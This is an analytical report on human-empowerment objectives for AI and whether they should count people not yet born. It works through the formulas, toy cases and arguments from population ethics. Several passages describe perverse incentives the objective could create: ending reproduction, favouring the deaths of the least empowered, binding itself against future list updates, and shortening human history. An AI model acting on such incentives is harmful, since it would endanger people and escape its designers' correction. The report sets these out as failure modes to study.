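# Should an AI that maximizes human empowerment count the control of people not yet born?

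## What an empowerment-maximizing AI measures, and where future people enter

An artificial intelligence (AI) system with an empowerment objective chooses actions that increase people's power, or control, meaning the number of different goals a person could reliably reach. Researchers measure it in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of goals. The usual alternative is to have an AI infer what people want and then pursue it. Researchers who prefer empowerment distrust that inference because people change their goals and the same behaviour fits many different goals. An AI that only expands what people can do can leave the choice of goals to them. Some of these researchers also worry that automated decisions will gradually take control away from people, and they want a system that counteracts this.

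An AI that maximizes human empowerment needs a list of the people whose power it should raise, and it is easy to draw up that list without considering when those people live. Many of the people who will live with a dam, a constitution or the loss of a species do not exist when someone makes the decision. This report uses "future people" to mean people who do not exist when the AI acts. Few authors have asked whether such an AI should count future people's control, and if so, whether it should count equally with that of the living, at a discount, or in some other way. But philosophers and economists have long debated what the living owe to later generations, and many of their arguments apply here once it is clear what the AI would measure.

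### Control as the capacity of a channel

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced this sense of "empowerment" in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted one utility function (a score for how good a situation is) that would suit any creature able to sense and act, instead of a new one for each case. They observed that very different creatures strive for situations with more options. A bacterium does better where there is sugar, a chimpanzee with higher rank has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things.

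To put a number on options they borrowed from the theory of communication. Think of the world as a noisy telephone line. The person's actions go in at one end, and the state of the world some steps later comes out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that line, the most information that the actions could carry through to the later state:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\,S_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S_{t+n}$ is the state $n$ steps later, and the mutual information $I$ is the number of bits an observer of the later state would learn about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. In the 2005 version, the person chooses the whole sequence in advance. Later work, which *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) reviews, lets the person react to events along the way.

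Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors, each to a different room, and has time to walk through one. Four actions lead to four distinct outcomes, so empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of the doors open onto the same room, three outcomes remain and empowerment drops to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If somebody moves the person to a random room whichever door they pick, empowerment is 0, even though the person still ends up in one of four rooms. With two doors and a one-in-ten chance of landing in the wrong room, the person has partial control, and empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

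The figure describes what the person could do, so someone who always takes the first door still has 2 bits. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, empowerment concerns only potential influence.

Capacity is a seriously flawed objective for an AI because it ignores whether the outcomes matter to anyone. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximizing capacity can prefer an interface with huge influence over irrelevant details to one that lets the person attain every goal they might hold. In their simulations of random one-step environments, capacity was positively correlated with a goal-based measure of power, but the two were far from interchangeable, and the measures compared agreed on the best state about half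 the time. The researchers do not claim that any of these measures is a safe objective by itself.

### From one goal to everyone's power over time

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, developed the goal-based measure. They set out a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and rebuilt it from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Of the measures above, only theirs covers both many people and a stretch of time, so it is the one to examine for future people.

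The AI works from a model of the world: a set of states, the actions open to itself and to each person, and the probability that a given combination of actions leads to a given next state. It forms no estimate of what a particular person actually wants. It does contain a model of how that person would behave if they wanted any particular thing. A goal $g$ is a set of states in which something the person might want is true. The *goal-attainment capability* of person $h$ in state $s$ is 1 if the goal already holds, 0 if the run of events has ended without it, and otherwise

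$$C_h^{g}(s)=\gamma_h\;\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^{g}(s')\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states $s'$, on the assumption that $h$ acts as someone pursuing $g$ would, that other people act as the model predicts, and that the AI follows its own policy. This is the probability of reaching the goal, marked down for delay by a factor $\gamma_h$ below 1. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$, a goal that $h$ will certainly reach in three steps scores $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$.

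*Individual power* adds up these capabilities over all the goals the person might have:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

If a person can choose among $k$ goals and reach any of them for sure, this is $\log_2 k$, as with the doors. The exponent $\zeta$ gives more weight to goals that a person can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2, and their axioms require it to be above 1. With $\zeta=2$, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses puts four outcomes within reach, each with probability one half, so the sum is $4\times(1/2)^2=1$ and its logarithm is 0 bits. Because the model of behaviour includes human error, a longer menu can lower a person's power. For a chooser of limited accuracy $\beta_h$, the best menu has roughly $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ items, or 19 when $\beta_h=3$ and $\zeta=2$. An AI that maximized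 channel capacity would keep adding items past that point.

So far there is one person. The power of all the people $\mathcal{H}$ on the AI's list, at one moment, is

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets the aversion to inequality across people. With $\xi=1$, a person with no bits adds 1 to the sum, a person with one bit adds 1/2, and a person with two bits adds 1/4. People with little power therefore make up most of the sum, and since $P$ rises as the sum shrinks, helping them raises $P$ the most. The effect of $\xi$ is strongest for people with the least power. If everybody has one bit and $\xi=1$, no gain to a second person, however large, makes up for cutting the first person to zero. At higher values, the same holds for gains spread over up to $2^{\xi}-1$ others, which is seven people when $\xi=3$. The protection is weaker among people with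 many options. Heitzig and Potham calculate in the earlier paper that taking one of $k$ options from someone requires giving at least two new options to another person who has $k$, or at least five to a person who has $2k$. They grant that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

Next comes time. Along one trajectory, meaning one possible course of events from the present moment $t$ onward, power is

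$$T=-\log_2\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}$$

The parameter $\eta$ works across moments as $\xi$ does across people: the larger it is, the more the AI prefers a steady level of power over time to one that rises and falls. The AI's own discount factor $\gamma_r$, a number between 0 and 1, gives each moment less weight than the one before. Heitzig and Potham keep it below 1 by assumption. Their "Impatience" axiom holds that shifting power to an earlier moment always raises $T$, and they class it among the standard axioms without arguing for it separately. This is harmless enough for an assistant that serves one user over an afternoon, but over centuries it is a substantive moral position, because it gives less weight to the power of people who live later.

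Since the AI cannot know which trajectory will come about, *long-term power* takes an average over them, with a parameter $\rho$ for aversion to uncertainty:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}$$

The AI is then exponentially more likely to choose an action the more it raises $L$, but it doesn't always choose the top scorer. Heitzig and Potham prefer this softer rule because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspect of power, and a system that fully maximized the measure might destroy that aspect.

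A small case shows the parameters at work. Its numbers are an illustration and do not come from Heitzig and Potham. Ana and Ben are the only two people, $\xi=\eta=\rho=1$, nothing is uncertain, and delays within a goal are too short to matter. If Ana can reach eight goals (3 bits) and Ben two (1 bit), the sum is $1/8+1/2$ and $P=0.68$. If each can reach four, the total number of bits is the same, but the sum is $1/4+1/4$ and $P=1$. That is $\xi$. Now let there be two moments, with $\gamma_r=0.9$, and let Ana and Ben always be equals:

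| Plan | Goals each can reach, first moment | Goals each can reach, second moment | Discounted sum | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 4 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Early | 8 | 2 | 1.15 | −0.20 |
| Late | 2 | 8 | 1.225 | −0.29 |

The even plan wins because of $\eta$. The early plan beats the late one only because of $\gamma_r$, and the two would tie if $\gamma_r=1$. A coin toss between the even and late plans has a long-term power of −0.12, slightly below the average of their scores (−0.11), because of $\rho$. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the same two people being there at both moments, so if Ana and Ben's grandchildren replaced them in the second column, every figure would stay the same and the early plan would still rank above the late one.

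### Where future people enter

Swapping in the grandchildren is a change to the list $\mathcal{H}$. In both papers $\mathcal{H}$ is a fixed set of people, and nobody joins it or leaves it. Heitzig and Potham know that this will not do at scale. In 2025 they wrote that issues with population ethics (the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist, and how many) "might arise" in very large contexts. By 2026 they called such issues likely. Neither paper proposes a list. Three are worth defining:

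- *Those alive now.* The list contains everyone living when the AI acts. The sum at each later moment runs over these same people, and no one born afterwards ever joins.
- *Those alive at each moment.* The list depends on the state of the world. The sum for the year 2100 runs over whoever is alive in 2100, so future people count from the moment they exist and stop counting when they die.
- *Everyone who will ever live.* There is a single list for all of time from now on, and each life appears on it once, whenever it takes place.

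An appendix of the 2026 paper contains a formula that would fit the last of these. It first condenses each person's power over time into one lifetime figure, with a weight on later power that might reflect life expectancy, and then sums across people. Heitzig and Potham decided against that order for their main measure, partly because a figure for everybody's power at a given moment lets them reason about the balance between generations, and partly because economists of growth and climate also tend to sum over people first, whereas philosophers of welfare more often sum over time first.

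None of the three lists can be used in the formulas as they stand. A fixed list requires a value for the dead. In the simplest case, a person with no remaining influence has 0 bits and adds 1 to the sum at every later moment, just like a living person with no choices. Removing the dead from the list means that any change in the number of people changes $P$, even when no individual's power has changed. A list of everyone who will ever live has the further problem that its membership depends on what the AI does.

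Whose empowerment an AI counts could change its behaviour drastically. Jacob Cannell, who argues for empowerment objectives in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), writes that an AI with a narrow list of specific people to empower may try to end reproduction, because children use up resources. He expects this tendency to fade as the list widens towards humanity in general, and adds that much will depend on how the AI recognizes whom to empower.

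Even a person on the list can count for almost nothing, because a separate discount factor reduces the weight of people further in the future. The factor applies once per step of the model, and a step can be any length of time. Heitzig and Potham used 0.99 in the experiment described below. If a step is one year, 0.99 gives people a generation (25 years) away a weight of 0.78, and people a century away 0.37. If a step is one day, the weight falls to 0.03 after a year and is effectively zero after a generation. Whoever sets the factor has to think in years, and the discount factors quoted from here on are per year.

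Heitzig and Potham expect the logarithm in $L$ to soften the effect of discounting. A delay that scales all the terms equally shifts every action's score by the same constant and leaves the AI's choices unchanged. They therefore say that their AI has a reason to avoid disempowerment in the far future too. That holds when everything at stake is equally far off. But if two plans give the living the same power and differ only for people a century away, the discounted difference is small next to the large sum the plans share. When a commenter objected that an empowering AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them, Cannell suggested tuning the AI's discount rate to match the human one, but warned that too much of this would pull the AI away from people's long-term interests.

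The planning horizon, which is how far ahead the AI plans, also limits which future people count. Heitzig and Potham assume, for simplicity, that every run of events reaches a final state after finitely many steps. A person born after that state adds nothing to any sum, whatever the list or the discount. Short horizons already cause trouble within one lifetime. In an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, which Cannell recounts, an assistant in a small maze opened a door for the agent it was helping and then stepped aside, as long as it planned far enough ahead. With a shorter horizon, it stood in the way to keep the other agent out of a tunnel with few options, which also kept that agent from the large reward at the end.

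The word "generation" appears in the 2026 measure at one point of substance. As an alternative to maximizing $L$, Heitzig and Potham suggest using it as a limit on an AI that otherwise assists whoever it works for. An action would be permissible only if

$$\mathbb{E}\,2^{-L(s')}\;\le\;\frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

The right-hand side is the value the discounted sum would have if aggregate power stayed at the current generation's level indefinitely. The AI could do anything that did not make the long run worse than a continuation of the present. Whether this protects anyone unborn again depends on the list used to compute $P$ and $L$, and on how much weight $\gamma_r$ gives to the period in which they live.

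### What researchers have tested

*Assistance via Empowerment* (Du and colleagues, 2020) has the person act at random and measures how widely the final states vary, as a proxy for channel capacity, which is hard to compute. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to tell which future states go with which actions, and uses it to estimate how much a person's actions influence the future. Both papers studied one assistant and one simulated user. Such early work typically took place in simple grids or video-game-like settings, according to *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025).

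Ellis and colleagues applied empowerment to writing computer code with a large language model (LLM, a system that generates text). They reason that a programmer has little control while typing predictable boilerplate and a great deal when making a real decision. So they trained an assistant to complete code only until an LLM could no longer confidently predict what came next. The results were good, though this version of empowerment looks only a few lines of code ahead. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. With simulated programmers on hard problems, the success rate rose by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by ordinary imitation.

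Heitzig and Potham tested their measure, with $\zeta=2$, $\xi=1$ and $\eta=1.1$, in a grid with one AI-controlled robot and one person. A locked door separated the person from the rest of the grid. The robot's objective contained no information about where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the person's way. Because there was only one person, the sum over people had a single term, so the experiment could not show what $\xi$ does when people's interests conflict.

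The closest anyone in this group has come to the problem of the list is a study of people whom the objective omits. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 5×5 grids with movable boxes and trained the assistant to raise the user's empowerment alone. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been next to an assistant acting at random. Across four types of assistant, with 100 random layouts each, the bystander ended up with less in 27% to 56% of layouts. Some of the harm was plain neglect: one assistant left a box that penned the bystander into a corner, because the user never needed to go there. (An assistant that instead guessed the user's goal and could freeze the bystander did far worse, at 96%.)

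Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the one-user objective had reduced the bystander's control, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the others. The user's reward was significantly lower. The two people were weighted equally, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. Their bystander is already present, so a designer who notices the harm can add a term for that person. The assistant computed empowerment only three steps ahead, and the same three characters stayed in the grid throughout. In none of the experiments described here does anyone die, or a new person arrive whose options depend on what the AI did before.

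### One stock, many generations

In the absence of such experiments, a pencil-and-paper case has to do. Take a fixed stock of $K$ units that neither grows nor decays. $N$ generations live one after another, each for 25 years, and one person stands for each generation. Generation $i$ receives $x_i$ units, and all the shares together make up $K$. The number of goals that a generation can reach is proportional to its share, and the unit is such that one unit buys one goal. Its power is then

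$$I_i=\log_2 x_i$$

so that 16 units give 4 bits, and half as many give 3. Let $\xi=\eta=1$. Only one generation is alive at a time, so aggregate power in each period is simply that generation's power, and $2^{-P}$ is $1/x_i$. Nothing is uncertain. If all the generations count and each period is one step of the model, Heitzig and Potham's long-term power reduces to

$$L=-\log_2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\gamma^{\,i-1}}{x_i}$$

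where $\gamma$ is the discount factor per generation, the yearly factor to the 25th power. Two generations that split 16 units into 12 and 4 have 3.58 and 2 bits. Without a discount the sum is $1/12+1/4=1/3$, and $L$ is 1.58. The derivation is a direct application of the published formula, though Heitzig and Potham themselves never apply it to generations. A generation that the list omits drops out of the sum. Among those that remain, equal shares are best when $\gamma=1$, and a lower $\gamma$ moves the shares towards the front.

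The logarithm is a modelling choice, and in a footnote on dividing resources Heitzig and Potham find it plausible that bits grow in proportion to money instead, since money can pay other people to make independent choices on one's behalf. Doubling a share would then double the bits and square the number of reachable goals. They expect, without a formal analysis, that their AI would generally prefer an equal split in either case, but the penalty for inequality would differ. The example also departs from their framework when shares are very small. In the 2026 measure, every state fulfils at least one of a person's possible goals, so individual power never falls below 0. In the example, a share of less than one unit gives negative bits, and a share of nothing makes the sum infinite, so an AI that followed the formula would never leave a generation on its list with nothing. The example's fixed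 stock also leaves out what one generation can build for the next. Knowledge, capital and institutions may give later people far more options than their share of the original units would suggest, or far fewer if their predecessors let those things decay.

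## The view that only people alive now should count

An empowerment-maximizing AI that counts only people alive now gives all $K$ units of the fixed stock to the first generation. Philosophers and legal scholars have defended similar positions for reasons unrelated to selfishness, although this allocation looks like favouritism towards the living.

### A duty needs somebody

The philosophical case for this view grew out of an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that people should act so as to produce the most happiness. Critics claimed that the theory requires people to have as many children as possible, so long as the children would be happy on balance. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, denied this. On his reading of the theory, every duty exists for some person's sake, and all that matters morally is how an act changes the happiness of the people it affects.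 He took "everyone should be as happy as possible" to mean that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. A couple who decide not to have a child therefore do not fail that child, because the child never exists.

Narveson imagines a king who tells the people of Fervia that their general happiness is about to rise. It turns out that a city of very happy Martians will join the country, which raises the average without making any Fervian happier. Narveson thinks that anyone who counts a happy newborn as a gain in general happiness makes the same mistake. The newborn has not become happier either, since there is no earlier state to compare. He considers it a matter of taste whether two million happy beings are better than one million equally happy ones. He adds that people have a duty to keep their promises, but nobody infers from this that they should make as many promises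 as possible.

Narveson argues that a couple do have a duty not to have a child if they know he would have a painful hereditary disease all his life, because once he exists they have inflicted suffering on someone. Decades later, he summed up his main point as a commitment to making people happy and not to making happy people.

Heyd (1992), in *Genethics*, ties all value to the needs, wants, interests and ideals of actual human beings, and denies that the world can have value apart from them. In his view, the arrival of human beings added creatures for whom things could be valuable, rather than one more valuable object. Whether it is good to have children therefore depends on the people deciding, and, religious duties aside, they owe the continuation of the human race to nobody but themselves.

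These arguments apply quite easily to control. Every option is an option for somebody, so if nobody is alive in 2200, nobody in that year lacks choices. An AI that sets resources aside for that year takes them from living people who would be worse off without them.

These arguments do not yet show that only the living count, though. Narveson's point does not depend on dates, since he says that a person's name refers to that person no matter when they live. A child who falls ill in 2100 from waste that somebody buries today will be as real as anyone now alive. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, says explicitly that what matters is the welfare of "present and future actual people". A person-affecting ethics, which judges acts by what they do to particular people, can thus include future people and still deny any duty to create them.

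The view that only people alive now count needs the further premise that people whose existence depends on the choice at hand are merely potential and have no claim in it. Heyd holds that potential people have no moral status. Large choices affect who meets whom and therefore who is born (the source of the non-identity problem), so his premise excludes almost everyone in the distant future. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) point out in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that on some such views human extinction would be morally neutral, or even good, apart from its effects on people living today. Heyd concedes that he has no conclusive argument for his thesis, and thinks his opponents have none for theirs.

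### The claims of the living

A more political argument focuses on people who already have too little. Climate negotiators often invoke future generations, and the United Nations climate convention names them. In *Against Future Generations*, Humphreys (2022) objects to framing responsibility this way. He examines the framing's history and its rhetoric of sacrifice and legacy, and concludes that it blurs important boundaries and lets governments nominally accept responsibility for an abstract future while giving up concrete, urgent responsibilities to people alive today.

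In *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023), Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Ayan Garg and Shubhangi Agarwalla reply to Humphreys, drawing on indigenous law and on environmental case law and practice. They argue that people around the world discuss duties between generations in broader and subtler ways than he suggests, and that this language has emancipatory power because it can help reshape international law around justice across time and space. They also want scholars to work with frontline communities so that the discussion stays close to real experience. Humphreys answered them and a second critic, Peter Lawrence, in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023).

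Jones (2025), in *No Future for Future Generations*, argues that international environmental law uses the concept of future generations in a deeply exclusionary way, because lawyers picture only some humans when they use it. A designer who used a population forecast to list the people whose control an AI should count would have to check whose descendants the forecast left out.

Humphreys is right that people can use talk about posterity as an excuse. The worry is somewhat different for an AI with a numerical objective, because its designer has to set how much future people count relative to the living, and others can inspect that number. His objection remains strong when the same resource could go to either group. In the fixed-stock example, each additional generation the AI counts leaves less for people alive now. The objection is much weaker when a single act, such as poisoning a river,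 harms both groups.

### What a frozen list leaves out

Suppose a designer accepts the view and freezes the list as the $N_0$ people alive when the AI starts. Suppose also that a goal counts only if its holder reaches it while alive, so that the dead have 0 bits. Let $D$ be a step by which all $N_0$ people will have died whatever the AI does. From then on, each of them adds 1 to the sum over people, and the sum is $N_0$ in every possible state of the world. With time counted from the start, the discounted sum in Heitzig and Potham's measure splits into two parts:

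$$\sum_{u<D}\gamma_r^{\,u}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\;+\;\sum_{u\ge D}\gamma_r^{\,u}\,N_0^{\,\eta}$$

The second part contains no state $s_u$, so it is the same for every plan, and the AI ranks plans by the first part alone. Today's newborns may live for a century or a little longer. Harm after that does not affect the ranking, even with a discount factor very close to 1. A plan that gives one living person one trivial extra option ranks above a plan that saves everybody in the year 2200 from losing all their options.

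Much of the effect of carbon dioxide emissions will come after everyone now alive has died. According to Schmidt and Barrett, most of what people emit today will leave the atmosphere within 200 years, but the remaining 20 to 35% can stay for thousands of years longer. An AI that counts only people now alive would count the warming they will experience and ignore the rest.

After $D$, the objective gives the AI no reason to choose one action over another, so Heitzig and Potham's soft choice rule makes all actions equally likely. People alive then would live alongside a capable system that acts at random.

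The problem is smaller before $D$, because people alive now will need people who do not exist yet. A girl born in 2026 will be 80 in 2106, and her options will then depend on doctors, farmers and bus drivers born long after her. The AI therefore has a reason to see that they grow up healthy and learn their trades. This is what Narveson calls an indirect effect, in which creating or helping a person matters because of what it does for others. But the reason weakens as the people on the list die. When only a few are left, the best-scoring plan serves them in their last years, however much everyone younger loses.

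### Children and grandchildren

Defenders of the view can reply that people care about their children and grandchildren, so an AI that serves the living will serve their descendants too. That reply would be strong if the AI pursued what people want. But in Heitzig and Potham's axioms, a person's power depends only on how attainable the possible goals are, not on what those goals are, so a wish that nearly everyone has counts for no more than a wish that nobody has.

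A woman who can either leave a forest to her grandchildren or sell it for timber, and is sure to succeed at whichever she chooses, has 1 bit of empowerment. An AI that permanently fenced off the forest or felled it all would reduce her to 0 bits. The objective gives the AI a reason to protect her ability to provide for her grandchildren, but no reason to care whether she does so, or to prefer fencing off the forest to felling it.

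A designer could drop the assumption that people must reach their goals while alive. The published definition allows this, because a goal can include states that occur after the person's death. "My great-grandchildren can live in this valley in 120 years" could then be one of the woman's possible goals, but it would add little to her sum because it is so far off. If her personal discount factor $\gamma_h$ is 0.99 per year, a goal certain to be reached in 120 years has a capability of 0.30. With $\zeta=2$, it contributes 0.09 to her sum, compared with 1 for a goal that already holds.

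The delay is the lesser problem. Every possible state must fulfil at least one goal, so some goal must cover the state in which nobody can live in the valley. If that is a separate goal and the AI settles the valley's fate now, either that goal or the goal of a livable valley becomes certain, and the other becomes impossible. The woman's sum contains 0.09 whether or not the AI leaves the valley livable.

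Dividing goals more finely can make a dead valley score higher than a habitable one. Suppose that a habitable valley could develop in eight equally likely ways, and that nobody alive can influence which. If each way is a separate goal, each has one-eighth of the capability, and after squaring, the eight together contribute 0.01. The dead valley is a single certain outcome and contributes 0.09. If the designer also includes the broad goal "the valley is habitable", the habitable future contributes 0.10 and scores higher. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this case, to which I have applied their published formula, but they acknowledge that the set of goals can distort the measure when some goals have many more variants than others. The AI's treatment of people who are not on the list would therefore depend almost entirely on how the goals are worded.

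Heitzig and Potham also mention a compromise in which the AI forms beliefs about people's actual goals and weights the possible goals accordingly. This would help because people's love for their grandchildren would then count directly. But the AI would again have to guess what people want, which is the problem that led these researchers to empowerment. Future people would also be protected only as much as the living happened to wish, which would probably protect grandchildren well but do little for strangers in 2300. Schmidt and Barrett note that future people, unlike most groups, cannot press their own interests in politics or markets.

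### A list that changes as people are born

Instead of keeping a fixed list of people, the AI could serve whoever is alive at each moment. Two different systems fit that description. An *updating* AI changes its list at each birth and death, but always plans with the current list. An *anticipating* AI accounts for future births and deaths when it plans, so when it evaluates the year 2150, it sums over the people who will be alive then.

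Suppose that Clara lives through the next century and Dev through the one after. The AI can build a cheap dam or a sound one. With the cheap dam, Clara can reach 16 goals and Dev, who inherits a ruin, 2. With the sound dam, Clara can reach 15 and Dev 16. Let each century be one step, with $\xi=\eta=1$ and a discount factor of 0.99 per year, which is 0.37 per century. The numbers are invented, and the scores follow from Heitzig and Potham's formula for $T$:

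| AI | Score of cheap dam | Score of sound dam | Preferred dam | Goals Dev can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen list | 1.22 | 1.21 | Cheap | 2 |
| Updating | 1.22 | 1.21 | Cheap | 2 |
| Anticipating | 2.03 | 3.48 | Sound | 16 |

When the AI has to decide, the updating system and the one with a frozen list count the same people, so they make the same choice. They act differently only once Dev is born. The frozen-list AI goes on ignoring him, while the updating AI starts to work for him and spends his century making up for its own earlier decision. The updating AI has learned nothing new, and it acts differently only because its list has changed.

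The neglect can appear within a year. An updating AI that chooses water pipes today gives no weight to the lead that will poison a child born next year, except so far as the poisoning affects people already alive. Neither Narveson's principles nor Bennett's support this, because the pipes will harm an actual person. A defender could reply that parliaments work in much the same way, since they serve their current voters and adjust as the electorate changes. But parliaments include people who expect to have children next year and vote with that in mind. The updating AI treats such expectations only as some of the many goals people might have.

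An AI that adds people to its list as they are born could come to resist these updates. By today's list, every newcomer diverts resources from people who count to people who do not. Heitzig and Potham argue that their AI will tend to make binding commitments when it can, because people plan better if they know how it will behave. If an updating AI foresaw its later behaviour, it would have another reason to bind itself, to keep its future self from diverting resources to people not yet born.

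The anticipating AI avoids all of this, but it does so by giving up the view that only the living count: a person who does not exist yet changes what it does today. Its list also depends on its own actions, and this exposes a serious fault. Everybody on the list adds something to the sum behind $P$, so every birth lowers $P$. With $\xi=1$, eight people with 3 bits each have $P=0$, and sixteen such people have $P=-1$. A birth counts as a loss even if the child will have plenty of choices and takes nothing from anyone. (It can still pay for itself if the child goes on to widen other people's options.)

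Deaths cause a worse problem. If a ninth person with no options joins the first eight, $P$ falls from 0 to −1. When that person dies and leaves the list, $P$ returns to 0. The AI would therefore have a reason to favor the deaths of the very people whom the aversion to inequality should protect most. If everybody dies, the sum is zero and $P$ is infinite. The problem comes from applying a formula for a fixed set of people to a changing list. Freezing the list prevents it, because deaths can no longer shorten the list, and this is the best practical argument for freezing it.

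Having the AI maximize the average instead of the sum does not solve the problem. The average still rises when a person with few options dies. It also rises when newcomers have more options than most, although nobody already there has gained anything, as in the example of the king of Fervia. Under a remedy closer to person-affecting ethics, the AI would ignore changes in who exists and compare plans only by their effects on people who live under both. This would work for the lead pipes if the same child is born either way. It would give no answer when two plans lead to entirely different people, as most large plans do over a century or more.

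## The view that every generation's control counts equally

The anticipating AI chose the sound dam even though it gave Dev, who lives a century after Clara, only 0.37 times her weight. On the view that every generation's control counts equally, his weight should equal hers. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, this means setting the AI's discount factor $\gamma_r$ to 1, so that a lack of options lowers the score by the same amount whenever it occurs.

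Their axioms exclude $\gamma_r=1$ only through the Impatience axiom, which is used in the proof only to show that $\gamma_r$ is less than 1. A designer could replace it with an axiom that swapping the power levels of two moments leaves $T$ unchanged, and the derivation would give the same formula with $\gamma_r=1$. The limit on permissible actions would need repair, though, because its right-hand side divides by $1-\gamma_r$. At $\gamma_r=1$ that side becomes infinite, so the limit forbids nothing.

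### Why the date should not matter

Most arguments for this view are about happiness. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, from the standpoint of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's unless there is special reason to expect more good in one of the cases (Utilitarianism.net, *Henry Sidgwick*). He applied this to time in *The Methods of Ethics*, arguing that the date of someone's life cannot change the value of their happiness, although effects on posterity are less certain. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination.

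Derek Parfit compared time with space in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger cannot excuse it by saying the stranger was far away. Parfit thought it was no better an excuse to say the victim lives far in the future.

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) compare saving one person from torture ten years from now with saving two people from torture a hundred years from now, with no other consequences. They think it clear that one should save the two. They grant that a pound now is worth more than a pound in ten years, but only because people expect to be richer by then and an extra pound matters less to the rich, a reason that does not apply to joy and pain.

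The same test works for control. Suppose an AI can either prevent one person, ten years from now, from losing their only choice between two goals for a year, or prevent the same loss for two people a hundred years from now. With $\xi=\eta=1$, each loss adds the same amount to the sum that the AI tries to keep small. At a yearly discount factor of 0.99, the early loss counts for 0.90 of that amount and the two later ones for 0.37 each, or 0.73 together, so the AI helps the one person. With no discount ($\gamma_r=1$), it helps the two. The point about pounds doesn't justify a discount here either. If later people have more options, the measure already gives their gains less weight through $\xi$ and $\eta$, and a discount for the same reason would count those extra options twice.

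However, control is harder to compare across centuries than pain is. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of possible goals from what large language models have learned about human goals, and those models learn from people who have already lived. If the list contained only half of the goals that people in 2300 could reach, the AI would underestimate their power and compensate them, because the measure favours the less powerful. In the fixed-stock example with $\eta=1$, each of them would receive 41% more units than a living person. Equal weight per bit therefore treats generations equally only if the list is equally complete for every century.

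The issue matters more because there may be a great many future people. Greaves and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century. That gives an expected 100 trillion future people, more than 10,000 for each person alive today. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are often what matters most about present choices.

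Much of the longtermist case concerns preventing human extinction, but the empowerment formula would give an equal-weight AI a reason to cut history short. Each further generation adds to the sum that the AI tries to keep small, as each living person did for the anticipating AI, so a history of 400 generations scores worse than one of 200 even if everybody in both has the same power. The formula is therefore usable only where the AI cannot affect how many generations there will be, as in the stock example.

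Longtermists also limit what they ask of people. Greaves and colleagues say that an act is morally required when its effects are much better than the alternatives' and the difference in personal sacrifice is comparatively small. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) says that the standard case for longtermism covers a small set of risks and supports only the claim that more work on them now would be very valuable. An AI that maximizes the sum of control across generations has no exemption for large sacrifices unless its designer adds one.

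### What equal weight asks of the first generation

In the fixed-stock example, with $\xi=1$ and any $\eta$, the AI makes the sum of the terms $\gamma^{\,i-1}/x_i^{\,\eta}$ as small as it can, where $x_i$ is again the share of generation $i$. It gains by moving a sliver of stock from one generation to the next as long as this lowers the later term more than it raises the earlier one. At the best division the two effects are equal:

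$$\frac{\gamma^{\,i-1}}{x_i^{\,1+\eta}}=\frac{\gamma^{\,i}}{x_{i+1}^{\,1+\eta}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{x_{i+1}}{x_i}=\gamma^{1/(1+\eta)}$$

With $\gamma=1$, every generation gets an equal share, whatever the value of $\eta$. Over 10,000 years there are 400 generations, so each gets 0.25% of the stock. If $K$ is 4,000, the first generation can reach 10 goals instead of 4,000, which is 3.3 bits instead of 12.0. The loss of 8.6 bits is $\log_2 400$, and it grows by one bit each time the number of generations doubles.

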